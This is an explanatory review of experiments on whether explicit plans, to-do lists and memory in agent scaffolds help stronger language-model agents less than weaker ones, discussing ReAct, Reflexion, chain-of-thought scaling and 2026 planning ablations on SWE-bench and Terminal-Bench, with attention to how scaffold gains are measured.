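# Whether explicit plans and memory help strong language-model agents less than weak ones

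## What plans, memory and scaffolds are, and how their help is measured

In a language-model agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, such as a search or a command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A job can take hundreds of such steps, and agents may drift, repeat themselves or stop too early. To help agents stay coherent, which means keeping to one goal and a consistent course of action over many steps, developers add aids such as written plans, to-do lists, files of notes and memory stores. Early models gained a lot from these aids. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found smaller gains for stronger models, or none, while others found that stronger models gained more.

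### One bug, with and without aids

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces, as a sample task, a user's bug report for Deepchem, an open-source library for machine learning in chemistry. The user reported that `get_shape()`, which returns the dimensions of a dataset, goes wrong after a call to `set_shard()`, which overwrites one piece of the dataset. The agent gets the report and a copy of the code, and has to produce a patch. The score depends on a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on a correct repair. The reference solution adds a line to the file that defines datasets.

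The bug is real, but the runs that follow are invented. The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop, which dates from 2022 and has the model repeat a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing the result. The model writes that it should find `set_shard()` and issues a search command. The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the transcript. The model then opens the file and writes and runs a short script, which triggers the bug and outputs the wrong dimensions. It edits the code, reruns the script, gets the right dimensions and submits. The growing transcript is the model's only record of its work. If the edit also affects another function that relies on `set_shard()`, nothing prompts the model to check it.

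For a bug of this kind, a to-do list based on a planner prompt in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) might tell the model to locate the function raising the error, read the code around it, apply the minimal fix, and check for other call sites (the other places in the code that use the function). The bare loop was likely to miss the last step. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a typical version of such a list in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Their scaffold prompts the model for a plan before it does anything else on a non-trivial task. The model can rewrite the plan at any time through a special tool, and the scaffold shows the current plan again before every turn without accumulating old copies in the transcript.

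A notes file instead records what the agent has found and tried. The agent might write that the script reproduces the bug, and that a first repair broke two existing tests and had to be removed. On a bug this small, the notes add almost nothing because the agent can still read the whole transcript. On a job of several hours, the scaffold will have cut most of the transcript, and the notes may be all that stops the agent from trying the failed repair again.

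### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it can write a request to run a command but cannot run it. The scaffold is all the software around the model that makes up for these limits: prompts, tools, control flow and memory. Many developers call it a "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms, but where it separates them, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" the finished product. The term also appears in policy papers such as United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the harness as the layer through which a model "receives context, proposes actions, uses tools,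 maintains state".

De Macedo (2026) argues in *What makes a harness a harness* that a harness needs four things: a loop, tools for perceiving and changing the surroundings, management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. The list doesn't include a written plan or a separate memory, so an experimenter can remove either one and still have a working agent. Research on their value depends on being able to do this.

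A scaffold can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold, has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, a command shell, and it never trims its history. It may not count as a scaffold on a strict reading of de Macedo's conditions. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. The SWE-bench project runs models in mini-SWE-agent to compare the models themselves. Its benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 human-checked bug reports like the deepchem one.

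The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every file the agent opens and every error message it triggers takes up part of the window. Anthropic also describes "context rot", in which models recall what is in the window less accurately as it fills.

Context management is the set of rules for shortening a growing history so that it fits in the model's context window. Fan and colleagues' fullest version works in two stages. When the history passes 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces bulky old tool output with a one-line stub. If the history still exceeds 85%, the scaffold replaces the oldest events with a summary, which the same model writes in a separate call. Compaction means replacing earlier history with a summary so that the same agent can continue. A context reset clears the window entirely and starts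 a fresh agent with only a handoff document to work from, as Anthropic explains in an account of harness design for long-running applications.

A memory module stores information outside the context window and brings it back later. The notes file is a simple example. Fan and colleagues' scaffold also saves the tool output it cuts, and the model can retrieve any piece by its number. More elaborate modules keep information from one session to the next. Context management removes information from the context window, and a memory module lets the model recover some of it. Many scaffolds do both, so an experiment that switches "memory" on may change both at once.

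An agentic trajectory is a step-by-step record of what an agent saw and did during a task. In reinforcement learning, it also includes the reward, a score for how well the run went. Developers train models on trajectories. If the successful ones contain planning and note-taking, a model trained on them may learn to do both without a scaffold prompting it.

### Plans and records

A plan sets out what to do next, and a record sets out what has happened. Real scaffolds often mix them. The long-running coding agent in a talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) has a feature list as its plan and a separate progress file as its record, but it also has flags showing which features pass their tests. The to-do tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, marks each item "pending", "in_progress" or "completed", according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*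 (2026). A half-completed list therefore shows both what has been done and what remains. The summaries in Fan and colleagues' scaffold include headings for the record, "Files touched" and "Errors & fixes", and for the plan, "Pending" and "Next step".

The distinction matters because plans and records could lose value at different rates as models improve. A capable model can often work out the next step from the bug report and the current code, so a stored plan adds little. But it cannot work out which repair it tried two hours ago once that text has left its context window. It has to find a trace in the files or try again, and greater skill only makes the search quicker. This suggests that plans will lose value sooner than records. However, a plan can also contain decisions that nobody could reconstruct, such as a choice between two equally good designs or a passing request from the user.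 A larger context window also makes separate records less necessary, even if the model is no more skilful. Either way, an experiment in which a to-do list makes no difference is weak evidence about whether notes help.

This raises three questions. Does the gain from plans and memory shrink as models get stronger? If so, has the ability to stay on course moved into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts? That would be internalisation, in which the trained model does by itself what a scaffold used to make it do. And how would that affect inspectability, the extent to which people can read what an agent intends and why? A supervisor can read a to-do list, but a plan that exists only as numerical activity inside the network is much harder to read.

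### Measuring whether an aid helps less

The scaffold gain is a model's success rate with a component minus its success rate on the same tasks without it. A single gain shows whether the component helps that model. To find out whether it helps strong models less, we need to compare the gains of at least two models. Statisticians call the difference between the gains an interaction between scaffold and model.

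Suppose a to-do list raises a weaker model's success rate from 30% of tasks to 50%, and a stronger model's from 90% to 94%. The gains are 20 and 4 percentage points, so the interaction (the stronger model's gain minus the weaker model's) is −16 points. The list appears to help the stronger model far less, but that model failed only 10% of tasks without it, so no aid could have added more than 10 points. The share of tasks a model fails without the aid is its headroom, and small headroom limits the percentage-point gain from any aid.

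Two other scales partly account for this: the share of failures removed, which is the gain divided by the headroom, and the change in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is −0.85 at 30%, 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.75 at 94%.

| Scale | Weaker model, 30% to 50% | Stronger model, 90% to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 4 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.55 |
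| Share of failures removed | 29% | 40% |

The weaker model gains five times as much as the stronger one in percentage points, and about one and a half times as much in log-odds. The stronger model gains more when the measure is the share of failures removed. All three comparisons use the same four numbers, so whether the list helps the stronger model less depends on the measure.

None of the three scales is correct in general, because each suits a different purpose or assumption about how the aid works. Percentage points suit a buyer who wants to know how many more tasks will get done. If the list catches a fixed fraction of the mistakes a model would otherwise make, the share of failures removed is the natural measure, and the stronger model should have risen from 90% to 92.9%. If the list adds a fixed amount to a model's underlying ability, log-odds are a reasonable choice, and the stronger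 model should have risen to 95.5%. The invented result of 94% falls between the two. Small flaws in the benchmark also matter. If faulty tests made 5% of the tasks impossible, the stronger model could never score above 95%, and the list would have removed four fifths of the avoidable failures.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use log-odds in their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models under several scaffolds. They do so because a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in capability than a one-point rise near the middle of the scale. In log-odds, it counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

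In published figures, the amount by which the scaffold's effect shrinks also depends on the scale used. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gathers success rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread therefore falls from 15.6 to 4.4 percentage points. As a share of the failures under the worst scaffold, it falls only from 20% to 16%, so most of the apparent narrowing could be because the stronger models have fewer failures left to fix. In log-odds, however, the spread still falls by about two thirds, from 0.74 to 0.24. I would not rely heavily on any of these comparisons, because the Claude range combines two models and the two ranges come from different scaffolds.

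A better way to avoid the headroom problem is to give the stronger model tasks hard enough that it, too, succeeds only 30% of the time without the list, and see whether the gain returns.

### Substitute or complement

*SemaClaw* (2026) asks whether the harness substitutes for model capability or complements it. A substitute would help strong models less than weak ones, while a complement would help them more.

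If the scaffold is a substitute, it supplies something a weak model lacks. For example, repeating the goal helps a model that loses track of it after twenty steps, but gives nothing new to a model that remembers it. Anthropic's engineers similarly treat each component of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such assumptions can become outdated as models improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) applies the idea of substitution by having a strong model build a scaffold that makes the task easier for a weaker one. Under this hypothesis, gains should shrink as models get stronger, and could turn negative once the component is only extra text to read. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the gains from complex scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent shrink in this way.

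If the scaffold is a complement, only a capable model can use it. A weak model may write a bad plan and then follow it, or fill its notes with errors and rely on them later. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each proposed step before the scaffold executes it, and the weakest model tested made so many harmful rewrites that it would have done better without the review. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, though they say their data cannot show it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the opposite prediction, that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against it.

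Both hypotheses could be true of the same aid. A model might be too weak to keep a useful plan, then strong enough to benefit from one, then strong enough to do without. The gain would rise and later fall, and a study with two models would show only a rise or only a fall, depending on which models it compared. The strength at which the gain rises or falls also depends on how difficult the task is. Anthropic found that a separate evaluator agent, which checks the main agent's work, was worth its cost only when the task lay beyond what the model could do reliably alone. The same model can therefore be strong for one task and weak for another.

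### What else can change the result

Two complete scaffolds usually differ in their tools and instructions as well as in planning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the plan. Even deliberately changing one component can change others. When Fan and colleagues replaced their file-editing tools with a bare command shell, the instructions, file tracking and automatic checks after edits also changed, so they attribute the result to the whole interface. According to SWE-bench, scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, partly because version 2 has models issue commands in a different format. Scaffolds also differ in how much computing they use. Gundlach and colleagues found that some raise accuracy only by using many more tokens.

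Which of two models is stronger can depend on the benchmark, so a model's size, which researchers often take as a measure of its strength, is an imperfect guide. Fan and colleagues tested three models from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family, the largest with 550 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and a Mistral model with 128 billion. With the same scaffold, the Mistral model solved 68.6% of SWE-bench Verified and the largest Nemotron solved 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs, the Mistral model scored 37.1% and the largest Nemotron scored 44.9%.

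Chance affects an interaction more than a single score, because the interaction combines four success rates, each with its own error. In the invented example, if the four rates are treated as independent, the interaction of −16 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points on 500 tasks, so it is clearly different from zero. On 89 tasks the standard error is about 8 points, and the same result is borderline. Using identical tasks with and without the aid usually reduces the error somewhat. But repeated runs are needed to show how far a score would move if the same agent tried again, and Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task.

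Many recent models can write out a long stretch of reasoning before they act, and users can often turn this up, down or off. Reasoning mode is harder to deal with because a model may draw up a plan while reasoning, even when the scaffold has no planning tool. The "no plan" condition therefore only rules out a *stored* plan. Fan and colleagues accordingly claim to measure the effect of a persistent planning scaffold, not of planning as a way of reasoning. Differences in reasoning settings can also distort comparisons between models. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, some models ran at a high reasoning setting and others at a medium one, and where a model had runs both at a high setting and with none specified, they generally kept the more accurate. If the stronger models in a study reason at length and the weaker ones do not, the stronger models' smaller gain from a to-do list might come mostly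 from the reasoning setting rather than from what the models learned in training.

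## Early experiments with large gains, 2022 to 2024

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 made written thoughts, self-criticism and memory stores standard parts of an agent, and led developers to expect a lot from these aids. Even the strongest models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, are several generations behind those of late 2026. A few of the experiments compared models of different strengths.

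### A household task with and without written thoughts

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, tested the loop of reasoning, acting and observing on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They gave the model, without training it for the task, a prompt containing a few examples in which a person had solved a similar task and written down thoughts between the actions. The model continued in the same style. The scaffold added each thought to the transcript, which the model read before its next step, but the thought had no effect on the outside world. For comparison, the researchers deleted the thoughts from the same examples to get an agent that only acted.

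One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game about a simulated home in which the agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1". Some games take more than 50 steps. In one, the ReAct agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It began with a plan to find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, and put it on a countertop. It listed the likely places and visited eleven of them before it saw a knife on the second countertop. It wrote that it had found a knife and needed to take it. After taking the knife, it wrote that it needed to go to the sink. It cleaned the knife there and put it on the first countertop, which completed the task.

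The action-only agent found the same knife sooner, in the second place it looked. It took the knife back to the first countertop and tried to clean it in the sink, although it had never gone to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then tried to take another knife from the third countertop, which also failed. It returned to the second countertop, tried to take the knife it was already carrying, and went back to the first to try cleaning again. It kept repeating these steps.

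The action-only agent's transcript contained everything it needed, including the fact that it had the knife. The ReAct agent's thoughts restated its progress on the task when the model had to choose its next step, but they added no facts about the house. A stronger model might have worked out that progress from the transcript alone.

Repeating the goal was not enough, however. In a third version, the agent's thoughts could state only the current goal and subgoal. This agent wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, but then picked up the dirty one and treated it as clean.

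With the best of six sets of examples, the agent succeeded in 71% of 134 games with full thoughts, 53% with the restricted thoughts and 45% with none. The scaffold gain from thoughts was 26 percentage points. The 34-point gain in the paper's abstract is over a different system, which was trained to imitate 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type and reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

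The gains on question answering were much smaller. Thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on a fact-checking test. The model did better on HotpotQA (29.4%) when it reasoned without searching. Thoughts helped most where the agent had to keep track of many actions that depended on one another.

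In 2022 the thoughts were the new aid, but most later studies include them in the baseline and measure what a stored plan or a memory adds.

### Plans, self-criticism and stored skills

An early test of planning alone gave much smaller gains. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-3 to devise a plan for a problem and then carry it out. On six sets of mathematical word problems, this raised average accuracy to 72.9%, from 70.4% with the standard instruction to think step by step. A longer prompt, which also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results carefully, raised it to 76.7%. In a sample of 100 problems, the number of answers that failed because of a missing step fell from 12 to 10 with the plan and to 7 with the longer prompt. The model was giving single answers rather than working as an agent, and no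 scaffold stored the plan. Still, the result suggests that a plan adds little when the model is already reasoning in writing.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave agents a written memory of their failures. After a failed attempt, a separate call to a model reads the transcript and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The scaffold then restarts the task and shows the agent up to three of these reflections. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, looked for the lamp on another desk, and failed. Its reflection recorded where the lamp was, and the second attempt succeeded. With GPT-3 in a ReAct loop, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing reflections.

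The reflections helped only under certain conditions. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% on its own and 68% when it wrote both tests and reflections. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with reflections alone, apparently because without tests it could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes are unreliable. On WebShop, the agent's reflections did not help, and the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

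A record can also be working code. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play the game Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program succeeded, the scaffold saved it in a "skill library" under a description of what it did, and later retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. In the paper's headline result, Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, but those agents also lacked other parts of its scaffold, so the version of Voyager without the library is a better comparison.

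In a new Minecraft world with four unfamiliar tasks and three runs of each, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and in 11 without it. The library mostly saved time. With it, the agent needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task, compared with 26 to 36 without it. The researchers also gave the library to their own version of AutoGPT, an agent that splits a goal into subgoals, and its successes rose from none to 4 out of 12. Voyager had less room to improve because it failed only one run without the library. Both agents used GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of model strength.

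Three other influential systems from these years bear less directly on the question. *Generative Agents* (2023) simulated 25 characters in a small town. Its scaffold kept a full plain-language record of each character's experiences, combined them over time into higher-level reflections, and retrieved them when the character planned what to do. The aim was believable behaviour, which is hard to compare with a success rate.

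*MemGPT* (2023) adapted a technique from operating systems, moving text between the context window and outside storage so that a model could work on documents longer than its window or continue a conversation over many sessions. This compensates for a small context window more than for a model's weak judgement.

*SWE-agent* (2024) changed the commands a model uses to work on software. A later paper, *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), credits this interface with making agents significantly better at navigating code, editing it and running tests. This is evidence that good tools help agents, but not that plans or memory do.

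### Gains by model strength

The clearest early data on model strength come from studying chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the reasoning that leads to each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with examples without reasoning on models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting made most models below 10 billion parameters worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of the three sizes of PaLM on three sets of word problems, without and with chain of thought.

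| PaLM size (parameters) | SingleOp (one step) | MultiArith (several steps) | GSM8K (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% to 46.6% | 4.2% to 15.8% | 4.9% to 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 87.9% to 85.6% | 7.3% to 73.7% | 9.6% to 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 94.1% to 94.1% | 42.2% to 94.7% | 17.9% to 56.9% |

On the hardest problems, the gain from chain of thought grew with every increase in model size, from slightly below zero to 39 points. On the one-step problems, only the smallest model gained anything, and the largest was already at 94%. On MultiArith, the gain rose from 11.6 points to 66.4 and then fell to 52.5. The largest model had fewer failures to fix, and chain of thought removed 91% of them, compared with 72% for the middle model. Someone who tested only these two models and looked only at the points gained could have concluded that chain of thought was losing its value. As with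 the invented to-do list, whether larger models seem to benefit less depends on the task and on how the gain is measured.

ReAct prompting also failed to help small models. Yao and colleagues compared four ways of prompting PaLM on HotpotQA: answering directly, reasoning only, acting only, and ReAct. ReAct came last with 8 or 62 billion parameters, so adding thoughts to actions lowered accuracy at those sizes. At 540 billion, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The researchers attribute the poor results in the smaller models to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples.

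They then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 transcripts that had ended in correct answers. After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods at both sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompted version of the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model outperformed every prompted version of the 540-billion one. The small models had lacked practice with the format more than the capacity to use it, an early hint that training could replace part of what a scaffold provides.

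Reflexion also reports no gain for a weaker model. Reflections left the accuracy of starchat-beta, an open model, at 26% on a set of Python problems, but raised GPT-4's from 80% to 91%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to specify one's own corrections emerges in stronger, larger models.

Their results for three OpenAI models on 100 HotpotQA questions complicate this conclusion. In a ReAct loop, reflections added 12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 25 for text-davinci-003 and 12 for GPT-4, listed from lowest to highest score without reflections. When the scaffold supplied the relevant passages and the model only had to reason, the gains were 14, 17 and 12 points, in the same order. The middle model gained most in both cases, which fits a gain that rises with model strength and later falls, although three models and 100 questions are weak evidence for this pattern. The agents also learned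 after each attempt whether their answer was right, and users of a real agent often cannot provide that feedback.

### Doubts about why ReAct worked

A large gain does not show that thoughts help the agent in the way the designers intended. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, returned to ALFWorld and changed the examples in the prompt. In one version, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, which turned them into something like a plan. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. In a third, they kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of household task. The table shows success rates on 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 games for the other two.

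| Model | Original ReAct examples | Thoughts moved to the start | Stock phrase | Examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The most damaging result is in the last column. Every model's success rate fell to almost zero when neither example matched the task at hand, even though the types of task share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating similar examples rather than reasoning. The knife transcript supports this conclusion. Yao and colleagues wrote an example for cleaning tasks in which the object is a lettuce, and the agent's plan for the knife repeats that example's plan almost word for word with the nouns changed, so a person had in effect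 written the agent's plan.

But similarity between example and task cannot alone explain the original gain of 26 points. Yao and colleagues gave the action-only agent the same examples with the thoughts removed, so the examples were equally similar to the task for both agents. Their worst set of examples with thoughts (48%) also did slightly better than their best set without thoughts (45%), although they never took examples from another type of task. Verma and colleagues did not run an action-only agent. Their results undermine the claim that ReAct gives a model a general ability to plan, but they don't show whether thoughts help when the examples fit the task.

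The stock phrase made little difference to the two GPT-3.5 models and may have helped GPT-4, but it cut the successes of Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original examples, by nearly half. The content of the thoughts may have mattered only to the model that could use it, though this is only a suggestion, since it rests on one model and 60 games. Oddly, GPT-4 succeeded in only 23.3% of games with the original examples, while Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4% for an older GPT-3 model. Prompts in this format evidently suited some models much better than others, regardless of their general strength.

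Few of these studies tested an aid at several levels of model strength, and those that did used tasks very different from the long ones people now give agents. Wei and colleagues tested many model sizes, but their models took no actions. Yao and colleagues compared sizes only on question answering, with a limit of seven steps. Voyager was tested with and without its skill library, but only with GPT-4 writing the programs. The models also had little or no training on agentic trajectories, and learned what an agent's work looks like from a few examples in the prompt. An aid could therefore raise their scores by making an unfamiliar format easier to follow, without making them better at keeping to a goal. That part of the gain should disappear for models that have learned the format in training.

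## Experiments that switch planning on and off

The early experiments tested thoughts and plans on models with little training in agentic work. Fan and colleagues come closest to a clean test of whether a plan still helps models trained for it. They removed only the plan from their scaffold and compared results for four open models on real bugs and command-line jobs.

### Removing the to-do list from a coding agent

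The plan is the to-do list described earlier. The model writes it before starting work, and the scaffold shows it again before every turn. The model edits the list through a tool called `update_plan`. Each item has a short instruction, such as "Fix the parser in foo.py", and a status. The model must keep exactly one item in progress, mark it completed as soon as the work is done, and resend the whole list whenever anything changes.

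For the planning-off condition, Fan and colleagues removed the tool, the planning instructions, the first-turn request for a plan and the repeated list. They kept the loop, the other tools and the context management. They also kept a general workflow in the system prompt, which tells the model to explore the code, read a file before changing it, prefer small edits, run tests and summarise the result. The experiment therefore measures what a stored, task-specific list adds to general instructions. The table shows success rates and average costs per task, without and with the list.

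| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% to 25.2% | $0.02 to $0.09 | 9.0% to 13.5% | $0.08 to $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% to 44.0% | $0.25 to $0.34 | 28.1% to 28.1% | $0.38 to $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% to 65.8% | $3.31 to $2.33 | 46.1% to 44.9% | $2.52 to $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 69.0% to 68.6% | $4.65 to $3.14 | 39.3% to 37.1% | $3.71 to $2.22 |

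Fan and colleagues tested each difference in success with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that the agent solved in just one of the two conditions. Only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its gain on Terminal-Bench was from 8 solved tasks to 12, and the 550B model's loss on SWE-bench Verified was ten tasks out of 500.

A lack of room to improve does not explain the contrast, because the 550B model failed 32.2% of the SWE-bench tasks without a plan. The plan changed the log-odds of success by +0.76 for the 30B model and −0.09 for the 550B model. A gain of 0.76 would have raised the 550B model's success rate to about 82%. If the plan had removed 13% of its failures, as it did for the smallest model, the rate would have reached about 72%. The 120B model is an even clearer case, because it failed more than half of the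 tasks and still gained nothing from the plan.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The 550B model's gain was 13.6 percentage points below the 30B model's, with a standard error of about 3.9 points, assuming the four success rates are independent. But the whole contrast comes from the smallest model. The effect hardly differed between the 120B and 550B models (−2.6 and −2.0 points), so these results look more like a threshold than a steady decline.

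### What the plan changed in the runs

To see how the plan worked, Fan and colleagues had another language model label each step of the runs by its purpose. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of a sample of the labels. The 30B model's median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 turns without a plan and 40 with one. With the plan, the share of runs that ended without any code edits fell from 68.6% to 27.8%, and the share that ended while the model was still looking for the faulty code fell from 58.4% to 10.4%.

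Five turns is too few for a model to lose track of its goal. The smallest model was stopping early, and the plan kept it working but did not obviously improve its repairs. Among the runs in which the model edited code, about 43% succeeded without a plan and 35% with one. Without a plan, the model probably reached an edit mainly on the easier bugs, so the lower figure does not mean that the plan made its edits worse. It does suggest that the gain came from persistence. A plain instruction to continue might have worked as well, but Fan and colleagues did not test one.

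The two strongest models had the opposite problem and kept checking their work long after editing the code. With the list, the 550B model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74 and the Mistral model's from 68 to 53. Most of the turns saved were checks after an edit. The list may have helped simply by giving the model a point at which everything was marked as done. Costs fell by about 30% for both models. For the 550B model, the cost per solved bug dropped from about $4.90 to $3.50, so a developer might keep the list even though it doesn't lead to more solved bugs.

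The 120B model got neither benefit on SWE-bench Verified. With a plan, it ended 24.4% of its runs without making an edit, up from 15.6%, and its costs rose. On Terminal-Bench, the plan cut short some of its longest runs and saved about a quarter of the cost.

### Strength, training and the design of the plan

Another of Fan and colleagues' experiments shows why a model's size shouldn't be treated as a measure of its strength. They replaced the tools for reading, searching and editing files with a bare command shell. The 30B model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. It kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but no longer had, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended with such calls. The 550B model's success rate rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command.

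A model's need for tools depends on what it has practised as well as on how capable it is, and the same could be true of its need for plans. Results from these two models alone suggest that stronger models need the tools less, but the Mistral model, which was as good as the 550B model at fixing bugs with the full tool set, fell from 68.6% to 45.4% with only a shell. It ended about a third of its runs without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, it scored higher without the other tools (43.8% instead of 37.1%), though the difference was not significant.

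There are other reasons to be careful about generalising from the planning result. Fan and colleagues tested the list only with their largest context window, 128,000 tokens, and ran each task once per setting. They tested no leading closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They also tested only one design of plan, and others may work differently. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares several formats for agents that work on websites. On its hard tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 1.5% of the time with a checklist and 3.8% with a plan written as a narrative. The narrative also did better than the checklist when two other models wrote the plans. These rates are all very low, but the comparison is relevant because a checklist is the format closest to Fan and colleagues' list. On easy tasks, very detailed plans could do harm, because the agent looked for an exact word or page section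 when a looser search would have worked.

### Removing the general workflow

Fan and colleagues kept the general workflow in both conditions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) also tested agents without it. They used SWE-agent, whose standard prompt gives the model a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They ran four models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with this plan, without it, and with several altered versions.

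All four models solved fewer bugs without the plan. The losses were minor for GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and for Devstral-small, a coding model with only 24 billion parameters. They were larger for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, especially DeepSeek-R1, which is also a reasoning model. Without instructions, Devstral-small still followed most of the standard workflow, and GPT-5 mini followed much of it but often skipped reproducing the bug. The DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. The plan made less difference for models that already had the habit of testing their work, which neither size nor training in long reasoning guaranteed. Liu and colleagues attribute the habit to training. DeepSeek-R1's results need some caution because in several of the altered versions, hundreds of its runs contained malformed tool calls.

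A strong model can also do worse with a plan if the plan is incomplete and the model follows it instead of its own better routine. When the researchers removed only the reproduction step from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, and they solved noticeably fewer.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success of all four models, including GPT-5 mini, which suggests that capable models can benefit from reminders too. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, agents saw their list even more often, but this did not help the stronger models. Agents saw different things in the two experiments (a general workflow or their own list), and the models and scaffolds also differed, so it is hard to say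 which difference matters.

Liu and colleagues also show that single runs can be misleading. GPT-5 mini at first solved 34 bugs only when it worked without the plan. After repeated runs, only 4 of these still showed that difference consistently. Across the four models, the number fell from 96 to 31. A difference of ten bugs, like the one Fan and colleagues found for their 550B model, could easily disappear on a rerun.

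### Whether the content of the plan matters

If a plan helps a weak model mostly by keeping it going, an empty plan might do the same. Chong, Wu and colleagues ran a control of this kind in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026). Their agents repeatedly rewrote small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, and could use feedback from a debugger, a code analyser and a speed profiler. A small early difference can send two runs in different directions, which makes comparisons of whole runs unreliable. The researchers therefore saved the programs at each round and tested only the next rewrite, with and without a separate planning step.

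Planning without feedback made the results worse, while planning based on feedback improved them, particularly for models that were weaker at reasoning. Replacing the plan with a fixed template of the same length and no content mainly hurt the weaker models. The stronger ones were largely insensitive to what the plan contained. Plans written by a strong model also partly helped a weaker model from the same family. These results fit the idea that a plan supplies decisions that a weak model makes badly and a strong model can make while writing the code.

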